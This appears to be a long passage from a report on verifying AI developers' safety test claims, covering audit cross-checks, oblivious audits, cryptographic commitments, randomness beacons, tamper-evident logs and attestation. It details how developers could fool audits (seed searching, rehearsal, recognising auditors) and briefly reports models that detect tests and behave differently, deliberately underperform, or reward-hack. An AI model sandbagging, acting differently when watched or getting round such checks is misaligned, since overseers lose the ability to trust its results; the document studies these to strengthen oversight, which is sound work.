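An auditor can do better by comparing the audit interface with what ordinary users see. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues show that this comparison can work even when the two sources don't match perfectly. Suppose the auditor's method of matching records is right with probability p, and the company has altered a share γ of the answers. The two sources then disagree with probability

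γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

compared with 1 − p for an honest company. The auditor counts disagreements and raises the alarm if there are too many to blame on bad matching.

They simulated a classifier that predicted high incomes for women only 24% as often as for men. The legal guideline they used requires at least 80%. An auditor with one source wrongly passed the company once it had changed about 32% of the women's unfavourable results. With a second source and a 94.2% accurate method of guessing gender from first names, the reported chance of detection was 70% with 127 cross-checks. The formula predicts about seven disagreements for an honest company and 43 for this one, which would make detection nearly certain. The 70% may therefore reflect something in the simulation that the formula leaves out.

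The auditor itself must measure how accurate the matching is. If the company supplies the figure, it can overstate the normal level of disagreement by enough to hide its changes.

For a chatbot, the regulator could send the same requests through the developer's test interface and through ordinary customer accounts. Individual answers would differ by chance, so it should compare failure rates. If there were no failures in 200 answers from the test interface and ten in 200 from the customer accounts, a split that uneven in the same direction would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. But if customers see a 1% failure rate, the regulator would need to send about 500 requests through each channel to expect five failures from the customer accounts, and a result of four against none could easily be due to chance.

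This check is impossible before release, when there are no customer accounts. After release, it works only if the developer doesn't recognise the regulator. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes a way to audit language-model services, explicitly assumes that the company can't tell an auditor's requests from a customer's. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest changing internet addresses and imitating normal users, but someone who asks hundreds of questions about weapons would presumably still stand out. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a growing concern that Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Audit tools of the trade*.

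### What the auditor already knows

An auditor that knows the correct answers to some questions can look for signs of faking, because a company that changes its answers to appear fair will usually get more of them wrong. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, prove that this check fails if the company knows what the auditor knows, because the company can then choose answers that look both fair and plausible. The auditor's labelled examples must therefore be private.

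Even private examples gave only partial protection in their experiments, which used census records and photographs of celebrities. Companies could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the task was to recognise smiling faces, the gap a company could hide shrank to zero as the test grew from 100 to 5,000 examples. In the other three cases they plotted, companies could hide some of the gap at every test size.

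The method does not carry over well to refusals. Faking fairness makes a classifier less accurate, but a developer that swaps weapon instructions for a refusal replaces a wrong answer with the right one. In a similar case covered by the theory, where the auditor's own labels already pass the fairness test, the probability of detection is zero.

A regulator would learn more if it privately knew which requests this particular chatbot gets wrong. Suppose the regulator has 20 requests, each of which the chatbot gets wrong for customers 20% of the time. An honest developer would return 20 clean answers only 1.2% of the time, so a clean set would suggest that the developer had filtered the answers or recently fixed the problem. The regulator could find out which by sending the requests again from customer accounts.

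### Changing the model after the test

A company can also answer every question honestly and then replace the model. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) calculate how unfair the new model could be on all other questions, assuming it must give the same answers to those already asked because the auditor could ask them again.

The answer depends on the model's capacity, meaning how flexibly it can fit any pattern of answers. For a model that can fit every possible pattern, the approval gap could lie anywhere in a range of width

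2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested)

The widest possible range is 2, from a gap of −1 to a gap of 1. Testing a tenth of each group narrows it only to 1.8. The formula depends on how many people the auditor tests in each group, not on which ones, so no choice of questions can narrow the range more than random sampling does.

The experiments used four kinds of classifier on three datasets. In 10 of the 12 combinations, a company could choose the settings that made its model hardest to audit while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. On the two larger datasets, the settings an honest company would choose for accuracy mostly produced models that were easy to audit.

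Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues didn't test language models, but a chatbot's developer could get around a test without a flexible model. The developer could store a refusal for each request the regulator had sent and change everything else. Any test covers a negligible share of the possible requests, so a finished test guarantees almost nothing about a model that the developer is free to replace. The regulator would need to keep sending new requests after release.

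The theorem is only about how far the old answers restrict a new model. Random sampling still gives a valid estimate of the failure rate of the model that answered, and well-chosen requests can reveal failures that random ones miss.

### Hiding the questions among others

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose an "oblivious" audit, in which the company doesn't know which of its answers the auditor will read. It works as follows:

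1. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate questions.
2. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor chooses some of the questions at random and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones it chose.

The third step uses a technique called private information retrieval. Suppose there are five stored answers and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0 and sends them to the company. The company, which can't read the encrypted numbers, multiplies each answer by the matching one and adds up the results. The auditor decrypts the total, which is the third answer. In tests with yes-or-no answers, one retrieval from a 128 MiB database took about 28 milliseconds.

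The auditor also includes some "canaries", questions whose honest answers it already knows, perhaps because it asked them through the public interface. If the company changes m of its N answers, and each of k canaries has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching at least one changed canary is

1 − (1 − q × m/N)^k

The table gives results for companies that wanted to hide half of their approval gap, when the auditor had 50 canaries and q was 0.8.

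| Prediction and groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The oblivious audit forced companies to change four times as many answers out of twice as many in total, so the share they changed only doubled. The chance of detection depends on that share. The share doubled because a random selection can look worse than the full set by chance, so a company needs a safety margin to be confident of passing. In these examples, even removing the whole gap instead of half didn't give the company the margin it wanted. A larger candidate set wouldn't by itself raise the chance of detection.

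The proposal assumes that the regulator can force the company to take part, that the candidate questions resemble real use, and that the auditor has reliable canaries. The company also sees every candidate question and can alter its answers to all of them. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues note that processing encrypted questions would prevent this, but would be slow and often require changes to the model.

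For a chatbot, the main benefit might be that the developer couldn't check all the chatbot's answers by hand. Suppose the regulator writes 10,000 requests and secretly reads the answers to 400. At a 5% failure rate, the developer needs only about 526 extra draws to replace every failure, but it would probably need an automated judge to find them. If the judge misses one failure in ten, about 0.5% of the answers will still be failures, and the regulator has an 88% chance of reading at least one. It would learn that the chatbot can fail but underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about ten.

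### Whether queries are enough

Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn by asking questions, even if every answer is honest. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs, isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and may miss jailbreaks or hidden triggers. They also can't test a product's safety filters separately from its model, and they learn little about how to fix the problems they find. With the model's weights, they could run stronger attacks and use further training to look for dangerous abilities the model doesn't normally show.

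Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithm-auditing company, rejected these arguments in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on her blog mathbabe. She doesn't have to guess which inputs matter, because she uses all the historical data she can get and looks at how a system treated real people. She thinks auditors should decide whether something is going wrong and engineers should find the cause. An auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest. She doesn't care how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

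The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of system in mind. A hospital's algorithm may have made thousands of decisions about patients, and unfair treatment should show up in the records. An unreleased chatbot has no such records, and even after release, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations may take some time to appear. O'Neil's method also depends on getting complete data, which is easier for the enforcement agencies she works with than for an auditor who must accept whatever a company provides.

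Cen and Alur treat black-box access as a minimum. Knowing only the training data or method isn't enough, because the same data or method can produce models that behave very differently. They accept that some audits need more than queries, for example to judge a developer's intentions, but think full access to the development process is often unnecessary. They also write that querying an AI system guarantees a true picture of what it would do in real use, whereas human recruiters could lie to an auditor about whom they would hire. The manipulation results show that this guarantee fails when the company can recognise the auditor and treat it differently.

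A recent experiment supports the case for queries, at least for small models that answer honestly. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. GPT-6 Astra could see only the models' predictions, but it found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. For two neural networks without planted flaws, it described them almost as accurately from queries alone as with access to their weights.

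It also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those were real features of the models but too small to count, while 15% of the 1,089 weren't there at all. A chatbot is much harder to test than these models, which took only 25 inputs and returned a single number.

Queries seem to work less well when a model hides what it can do. *AuditBench* (2026) cites an exercise in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. The exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), involved only ten models and one team of investigators, so it can't show how often such models escape detection.

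Queries from unrecognised customer accounts are probably enough to check a claim about how often the chatbot fails on ordinary requests. They can't establish that nobody could ever get weapon instructions out of it, though access to the weights would let the regulator test that claim much more thoroughly.

### Using old transcripts to find new questions

The regulator might still use the developer's 100 conversations as leads. Slater and colleagues tested a similar idea with Petri, a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a situation and tries to provoke bad behaviour from the model under test. Other models then score the result from 1 to 10. In some runs, they gave the auditor transcripts from an earlier, related test of the model under test, labelled to show which ones contained the behaviour.

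Average scores for reward hacking, defined in this study as cheating on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, rose in all four pairings of auditor and tested model when the auditor received both the transcripts and the abstract of the paper describing the related test. When GPT-5.6 Sol audited Grok 4.5, for example, the score rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract without any transcripts. The transcripts made no difference when the instructions described reward hacking in another way, and they had no consistent effect on two other kinds of bad behaviour.

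These auditors apparently learned more from a short explanation of how to provoke the behaviour than from examples of it. A regulator might therefore benefit from asking the developer for a description of its testing methods as well as its transcripts. The regulator also has poorer leads than the auditors, because they could look up failures and the developer's transcripts contain only refusals. But the refusals show which topics and wordings the developer tried, so the regulator could start with those missing from the transcripts.

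The study also shows how much an evaluator's choices can affect the result. When one copy of Grok 4.5 audited another for reward hacking, the average score was 4.8 with the default instructions. It fell to 1.3 when the auditor could draw on a real software project, and rose to 9.1 when the auditor had the transcripts and abstract. An evaluator that tried all three set-ups and published only one could make the same model look almost blameless or almost certain to cheat. Evaluators that choose their own prompts should therefore report every set-up they try, just as developers should.

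## Fixing prompts, seeds and the number of draws in advance

When a developer says it drew 100 outputs and submitted all of them, or an evaluator says it reported every set-up it tried, readers have to take their word for it. Such statements are easier to check if the developer or evaluator fixed its plan before seeing any results and couldn't change it afterwards. Cryptographic commitments make this possible even when the plan has to stay secret for a while.

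### How a commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins with 185f8db3. Changing a single letter gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

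Suppose the developer writes a file specifying "chatbot version 7, temperature 1, these 100 requests, one draw each". It publishes the file's fingerprint on Monday, runs the test on Tuesday and gives the regulator the file on Wednesday. The regulator recalculates the fingerprint from the file and compares it with Monday's. If the developer had changed the temperature or replaced a request after Monday, the two wouldn't match. Rivals couldn't read the plan from the published fingerprint.

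Someone who has only a file's fingerprint might still be able to guess what the file contains. If it contains only a number of failures between 0 and 100, anyone can calculate all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string, called a salt, to the file before hashing it. The developer later reveals the salt together with the file.

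A fingerprint doesn't show when the developer made it, so someone else has to record the date. The developer could also publish fingerprints of ten different plans and later reveal only the plan that turned out best. And it could write "one draw each" in the plan and still run each request 50 times in private.

### What to fix before the first draw

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) shows how much a result can depend on choices that were not fixed in advance. She ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull an estimate towards it. Each extra version of an experiment like this takes seconds and costs pennies. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported that language models show strong anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse effect.

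The table adapts her template for preregistered experiments to safety transcripts.

| What to fix | What to record | What a developer could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Fingerprint of the weights and any compression, or the interface version and date for a hosted model | Test several versions and name the safest one afterwards |
| System prompt | The full text, word for word | Add warnings after seeing the failures |
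| Sampling settings | Temperature, rules that exclude unlikely tokens, length limit | Report the settings that gave the fewest failures |
| Prompt set | Every request, or the rule for drawing them | Drop the requests that went badly |
| Number of draws | Draws per request and in total | Stop when the results look good |
| Judging rule | The judge's version, instructions and cutoff | Switch to a more lenient judge |
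| Failed runs | What counts as a technical failure, and how many retries are allowed | Call a harmful answer "malformed" and rerun it |

The choice of judging rule can determine a study's result. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) collected 60,112 scored answers from six leading models. Detecting refusals by keyword instead of using a judge model would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. Asking the same questions with or without multiple-choice options also changed the measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points, partly because the two formats needed different scoring methods.

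The plan should also specify which result would count against the developer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. Kaur would add the harm categories and failure rates the test should be able to detect.

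A rule for failed runs also needs to be set in advance, and it is easy to forget. Servers time out and programs crash, so banning all retries would punish honest developers. But a developer that decides afterwards which runs "failed" can discard unsafe answers one at a time, and the remaining transcripts then can't put an upper limit on the model's rate of unsafe answers. A safer rule is to repeat a crashed run with the same seed and count it as unsafe if it still produces no answer.

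Whole tests can also fail or stop early. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for checking claims that an AI research agent has discovered something. New agents try to match the first agent's score without receiving its experimental results. In two of the paper's examples, none of 96 attempts succeeded, which gives a 99% upper limit of 4.68% on the success rate. This limit comes from the formula behind the rule of three, with 1% in place of 5%.

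Under this protocol, every audit uses up part of an error allowance set in advance, even if nobody finishes it. A regulator that accepts a total error of 5% could likewise let the developer start up to five tests and allow each one 1%. A clean set of 100 would then give a ceiling of 4.5% instead of 3%, and the developer would gain nothing by abandoning a test that was going badly.

### Why the submitter can't choose the seed

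If the developer commits to everything in the table and to a seed for each request, the regulator can replay each answer with the method from Karvonen and colleagues. But the developer could have tried other seeds before committing.

A developer who tries out seeds before committing to them is still doing best-of-n selection, just earlier, because each seed gives a fresh draw. If the chatbot fails on 20% of draws, the developer needs to try only 1.25 seeds per request on average to find one that gives a refusal.

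Requiring one seed for the whole bundle would make the search harder. At a failure rate of 20%, the developer would have to try about five billion seeds on average to find one that gave 100 refusals. At 5% it would need about 169, and at 1% fewer than three. A single seed would therefore stop developers from hiding a high failure rate but not a low one.

A developer that commits to its method for generating seeds can still influence them if it supplies one of the inputs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system for proving that a hosted model produced a given answer. The company commits in advance to its weights, hidden prompts, sampling rule and the secret key behind its sampling noise. But it also draws a fresh random number for each attempt, and Song lists redrawing that number among the things the system doesn't prevent.

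Calculating the seed from the commitment's own fingerprint doesn't stop the developer from picking a favorable seed. Nobody can predict the fingerprint, but the developer can add a space to the file, get a new fingerprint and try again until it gets a seed it likes. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured a similar attack on a system that divides a model's computation into chunks and checks a random few. In their test on the small model GPT-2, a cheater faked two of 25 chunks, and a random check of ten would have caught it 65% of the time. When the cheater's commitment determined which chunks to check, the cheater changed the commitment until the check missed both fakes. This took three attempts on average, at 12.5 milliseconds each, and never more than 16 in 200 trials.

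The seed therefore has to come from someone other than the developer, after the commitment. The regulator could supply it, but outsiders would then have to trust the regulator. A hostile regulator with a copy of the chatbot could search for seeds that make it fail, just as a developer can search for seeds that make it refuse.

A randomness beacon protects both sides. The drand network, for example, publishes a new random value every three seconds, and its operators have to cooperate to produce each one, so no single operator can predict or control it. The parties can calculate the seed for request number i as

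seed = SHA-256(beacon value, commitment, i)

with a beacon round that they agreed on before the commitment. Lim and Yong warn that the developer gets its retries back if it can choose among past rounds, or register several commitments and keep one. The regulator also needs a rule for a developer that sees its seeds and then withdraws.

### Choosing which transcripts to inspect

A beacon can also decide which transcripts the regulator reads. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) presents NoCherry, a protocol for owners of private data, such as a secret set of test questions. The owner wants to show that the questions are good without publishing them all, and outsiders want to be sure that the owner didn't pick the best ones to show.

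Suppose the developer holds 1,000 transcripts and the regulator has time to read 100. NoCherry would work as follows:

1. The developer hashes each transcript with its own salt. It signs a list of the 1,000 fingerprints, which also states the share to reveal (10%) and the number of the current beacon round.
2. It sends the list to several servers run by independent operators. The servers never see the transcripts. Each one records when the list arrived, and refuses it if the beacon value that will decide the selection is already out or due within a second.
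3. The deciding value appears two rounds after the one named in the list, so three to six seconds after the developer signs it. This value and the list's own fingerprint determine which 100 transcripts the developer must reveal. Each server signs a receipt that records the selection.
4. The developer reveals those transcripts and their salts. Anyone can then check the signatures and the beacon value, calculate the selection again and compare the fingerprints. A selected transcript that the developer doesn't reveal should count as a failure.

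Naming the round in the list keeps the servers' selections consistent. Without it, a list that reached some servers just before a new beacon value and others just after could get two different selections. When Karamuk and colleagues spread the arrivals over one second, this happened in 19 of 60 trials without a named round and in none with one.

Fixing a list first and then drawing from it with public randomness is an older idea. Karamuk and colleagues point to a 2004 internet standard for choosing committee members and to election audits that check a random sample of ballots.

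If k of n transcripts are bad and the beacon selects m, the chance of selecting at least one bad transcript is

1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. "Bad" can mean harmful, fabricated or missing, and the formula assumes that the regulator recognises a bad transcript when it reads one. The table gives results for 100 transcripts selected from 1,000.

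| Bad transcripts | Chance of catching at least one | Chance of escaping, one attempt | Chance of escaping, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 41% | 59% | 99% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% | 88% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 0.45% | 2.2% |

A 10% sample usually reveals widespread problems but misses a single bad transcript. The chance of finding a bad transcript barely changes in a larger collection if the number of bad transcripts and the share inspected stay the same. If the developer will hand over all 1,000 transcripts, the regulator should run an automated judge on every one and use the random sample to check the judge.

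### Repeated attempts and the naming rule

The last column of the table shows what happens if the developer can try again in secret. It could register five lists of the same transcripts, each with different salts or in a different order, and get five different selections. It would then show the regulator only the receipt for a selection that missed the bad transcripts. The developer is caught only if all five selections include a bad transcript. If each does so with probability P, the chance of this is P^5, which for ten bad transcripts is 0.65^5, or about 12%. Extra lists take almost no time to make, since NoCherry can prepare a list of 100,000 items in a fraction of a second.

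Hidden attempts also make fines less effective. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that, when one item is bad and 10% of the items are sampled, the fine must be at least nine times the gain from cheating to make cheating unprofitable. With five hidden attempts, it must be at least 99,999 times the gain.

In NoCherry, the regulator and the developer agree on a name for the audit and a set of servers before the developer registers anything. Each honest server accepts only one list under that name, and the regulator requires a receipt for the same list from every server in the set. If at least one server is honest, the developer can get all the receipts for only one list.

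The developer could still wait for the beacon value and, if it disliked the selection, claim that a server crash had forced it to start again under a new name. The excuse would be plausible, because some honest registrations failed in the researchers' own tests when the arrival times were far apart. The regulator therefore asks the servers directly which list they hold under the agreed name. If they hold one, that list is used for the audit, and the developer fails unless it produces all the receipts and the selected transcripts. A genuine server failure can make an honest developer fail too.

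The rule doesn't help a regulator that accepts any name or signing key, because a submitter can easily create another. Karamuk and colleagues plan to use NoCherry among invited institutions, each with one known identity.

NoCherry also can't show that the list was complete. Suppose the developer drew 1,250 outputs, deleted the 250 failures and registered the remaining 1,000. Any random selection from those would contain no failures, and every check would pass. The missing 250 would show up as gaps only if the developer had committed to its plan before generating the transcripts, with seeds it couldn't know in advance.

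### Preregistration in AI evaluation

Scientists fix their plans in a simpler way, by filing them with a public registry before collecting data. Vaccaro describes how this practice, called preregistration, spread in psychology after a 2015 project tried to repeat published studies. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the repetitions. Preregistered studies tend to find smaller effects and report more null results.

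Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. He registered his own study on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, and then realised that one set of questions meant to measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) didn't measure it. He added new questions in an addendum and kept the old ones as a comparison. Readers can see the change because the original plan is still on record.

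Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, kept an unusually frank log of such departures. A model played a text adventure and had to say whether it had completed its quest, which the game's software could verify. Bronder drafted the rules for the first series while it was running but before reading any results. He saved the rules for the second series 18 seconds before launch, and the run's records show which version of the code it used. They also show that a side experiment started with unsaved changes to the code.

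By the third series, Bronder had a formal approval step, an independent audit and a trial run. He had predicted how the narrator's tones would rank by the false claims they produced, with a heroic voice producing the most. The data didn't support this ranking, and he reported that. He also logged two defects in the program that checked the narrator's numbers.

Bronder kept his rules in his own code repository, where he controls the dates. He argues that faking the order of events would have required fabricating hours of run records. This is a fair defence for a small academic study, but a developer with a product to release might consider the effort worthwhile. Bronder plans to use an outside registry and cryptographic timestamps for his next series. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) has the same weakness, because its plan existed only as dated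 entries in a private repository.

Outside registration makes the dates credible, but it doesn't ensure that researchers follow the plan. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out important medical information, compares what its researchers registered with what they did. They had planned a second, structured evaluation of every response in the main run, but they evaluated only 245 of 3,600 this way and never carried out a registered check on that evaluation.

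*What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026) is a study of how small systems learn arithmetic. Marincat deposited his rules with an outside archive before generating any seeds. He had planned to test none of the 60 systems until all had finished training, but his software tested each one as it finished. He had therefore seen results before he corrected an error in the list of planned tests. He reports that the correction did not change the results. Readers can take these departures from the plan into account because he disclosed them, which a developer seeking approval might not do.

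### A protocol for 1,000 transcripts

Commitments, beacons and preregistration each prevent a different kind of selection, so a regulator could combine them. In the table, "established" means that people already use the technique elsewhere, and "new" means that the use or combination is proposed here for safety transcripts. The protocol as a whole is also a proposal.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. The regulator and the developer agree on a name for the audit, a set of servers, the beacon rounds and a deadline. | The naming rule comes from Karamuk and colleagues, who have tested the software but not yet reported on its use in practice. |
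| 2. The developer registers a salted fingerprint of the weights, system prompt, filters, sampling software and settings. | Established. Song has companies commit to a similar list. |
| 3. The regulator registers a salted fingerprint of 10,000 secret requests, the judging rule, the pass mark and the rule for failed runs. | Commitments and preregistration are established. Binding the regulator as well as the developer is new. |
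| 4. The agreed beacon value selects 1,000 of the requests and determines one seed for each. | Selection by public randomness is established. Using the same value for the chatbot's seeds is new. |
| 5. The regulator reveals the 1,000 requests. The developer runs each one once and registers fingerprints of all the transcripts by the deadline. A crashed run keeps its seed, and a missing answer counts as unsafe. | New, though Ning and colleagues also count incomplete audits. |
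| 6. The developer hands over every transcript. A second beacon value selects 100 for replay on a trusted copy of the model. | Random selection and replay both exist. The combination is new. |
| 7. The regulator judges all 1,000 and publishes the number of failures. Both sides publish any departures from the plan. | Established in preregistered research. |

The protocol also needs a rule for late changes. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) allowed a change only if it left the requests, the reading of the answers, the scoring and the order of calls untouched, and only if the researchers recorded it and did a dry run first. Any other change required a new registration. The paper reports two exceptions to this rule.

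If the judge finds no failures in the 1,000 transcripts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. This bound applies to failures that the judge can recognise, on the regulator's 10,000 requests under the registered settings. With three failures, the bound would be about 0.8%, which might still meet the pass mark.

A developer whose chatbot failed 5% of the time would have to replace about 50 answers to submit 1,000 with no failures. If replay exposes every replaced answer, replaying 100 chosen at random would catch at least one with probability 99.6%. At a failure rate of 1%, the developer would need to replace only about ten, and the probability would fall to 65%. If that is too low, the regulator could replay all 1,000.

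A regulator with its own copy of the chatbot could generate the answers itself and skip most of these steps. The protocol is more useful when the regulator can arrange only a limited replay, perhaps on the developer's premises. It also lets outsiders check that neither side chose the final requests or the seeds. But it can't show that customers will get the model the developer registered.

### Rehearsing before the commitment

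The protocol keeps the requests secret until the developer has committed to a model. If the developer knows or supplies the requests, it can try them out privately before committing to anything.

Suppose the chatbot fails half the time on one request in ten and never on the others, for an average failure rate of 5%. The developer starts with about 1,100 requests, tries each one ten times and keeps only those with ten refusals. This takes about 11,000 draws and removes 99.9% of the dangerous requests. The developer then commits to 1,000 of the remaining requests, waits for the beacon and runs each one once with the seed it receives. It has about a 95% chance of getting 1,000 clean transcripts. If all 1,000 are clean, the regulator would calculate a ceiling of 0.3% on the failure rate, although the rate on the original requests was 5%.

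The beacon also doesn't help if the developer rewrote the system prompt during the rehearsal, because by the time the developer commits, the chatbot's failure rate on the known requests really is low.

In Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried. A researcher who tried fifteen before settling on one hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, but readers need to know the number. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of how further training affects models' safety, similarly discloses which comparisons the researchers registered only after seeing a result from one seed.

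Disclosure still depends on the developer's honesty. A commitment can prove what the developer planned, but proving that it made no other runs would require trustworthy records from the computers themselves.

Even when the requests are secret, the developer can guess the topics and practise on similar requests. This does less harm than rehearsing the actual test. If the practice also makes the chatbot refuse dangerous requests that the developer has never seen, the chatbot is safer and the low failure rate is accurate.

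## Logs and attested runs

The developer can rehearse in secret because nobody else sees what its computers are doing. If its software recorded every run in a log as it happened, and the developer couldn't change the log afterwards, the regulator could count the discarded outputs and the private trials. Engineers know how to build a log that exposes later changes, but ensuring that every run gets into it is much harder.

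### How a tamper-evident log works

In the simplest design, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If the developer deletes a failure from entry 40, the fingerprint stored in entry 41 no longer matches. The developer then has to rewrite entry 41, which changes its fingerprint, so entry 42 has to be rewritten too, and so on to the end of the log. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest fingerprint will notice that it has changed.

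To check a chain like this, an outsider has to read all of it. A hash tree is quicker. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, uses one to record what AI agents do on personal computers. The software fingerprints each entry, fingerprints those fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until only one value remains, the root. With four entries whose fingerprints are h1 to h4, and a hash function H:

h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), root = H(h12, h34)

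To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the developer gives the regulator the entry along with h4 and h12. The regulator calculates h3 from the entry, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and compares the result with the root it already holds. The proof needs one fingerprint for each level of the tree, so in Zhang's system a proof for a log of 10,000 entries takes only 448 bytes, or 14 fingerprints of 32 bytes each.

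The regulator can also check that nobody has rewritten the old entries. If the log grows from four entries to eight, the new root is H(old root, h5678), where h5678 is the root of the four new entries. The developer supplies h5678, and the regulator checks that hashing the old root with it gives the new root.

Both checks depend on the regulator having a root that the developer can't replace. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the machine could stop the software, edit the records and rebuild the whole tree. A dishonest operator could also keep two logs and show a different one to each auditor. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system for recording agents' runs in which independent witnesses sign each new root, so an operator can't keep two logs without the witnesses' help.

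### What an entry should record

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months, but it doesn't prescribe a tamper-evident format. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's design has fifteen types of record, including model calls, tool calls, file changes and human approvals. The table adapts this design to safety transcripts.

| Field | What it records | What the regulator can use it for |
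|---|---|---|
| Run | An identifier for the run and for any run that started it | Connecting retries and sub-tasks |
| Draw number | The output's place among all outputs for the same prompt | Counting discarded outputs |
| Time | A timestamp from an outside service | Checking that the run came after the commitments |
| Model | The version and a fingerprint of the weights | Detecting a substitute model |
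| Input | The whole conversation, including the system prompt | Comparing the test with what customers get |
| Sampling | The settings and the seed | Replaying the output |
| Output | The answer, any reasoning, and any change made by a filter | Judging the answer |
| Tools | Every call and response, and any effect on files or networks | Seeing what an agent did as well as what it wrote |
| Software and hardware | Versions of both | Explaining small mismatches in a replay |
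| Redactions | Where the developer removed something, and how | Telling private data apart from missing evidence |
| Seal | A signature and the entry's position in the log | Detecting later changes |

The developer could put only salted fingerprints in the log and keep the text until the regulator asks for it.

In tests on ten workloads, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's software recorded every expected model call and every expected tool call of the kind tested, and detected all three kinds of tampering in the tests. But it captured only about 65% of the types of evidence that the workloads should have produced, because it doesn't yet cover some kinds of event. It also drops or summarises events when its local storage is full, so that logging never delays the agent. That may suit an office assistant, but a safety log should instead delay each answer until its entry is in the log.

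A signature shows who vouched for an entry, but the entry may still be false. Whoever holds the signing key can sign an invented record, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out, and no later check will detect it. The developer could therefore log refusals that a person wrote instead of the model, and every proof would still succeed.

### Attestation

Secure hardware can keep the signing key from the developer. Some chips can isolate and encrypt part of a computer so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs inside it. This protected part is called an enclave, or trusted execution environment. When the enclave starts, the chip fingerprints the software inside and signs the fingerprint with a key that the owner can't extract. The result is called an attestation.

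*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) explains how to check an attestation. The verifier confirms that the signature traces back to the chip's maker and that the fingerprint is on an approved list. The verifier also sends a random number beforehand and checks that the attestation contains it, which rules out an old one.

Bicakci's design is for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. For each application, the enclave signs a record that ties the input and output to the model, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the time. A record like this would expose the lawyers' refusals if the approved software signs only text that the model generates inside the enclave.

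Attestation does not show whether a model is good. Bicakci warns that a biased model produces attested but biased assessments. Similarly, an unsafe chatbot would produce attested weapon instructions. If the agency keeps its own list of what is approved, it has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer that an independent body keep the list.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, apply attestation to safety tests. They assume that the developer won't hand over its weights and that the auditor won't reveal its questions. Their protocol has three steps:

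1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer can compress it inside another enclave, which publishes a signed statement linking the two versions.
2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor both check the enclave's attestation. The developer then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links fingerprints of all three to the result. The statement goes into a public log.
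3. **Use.** The developer loads the model into an enclave that serves customers. This enclave compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the log and stops if they differ. With each answer, the customer gets a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

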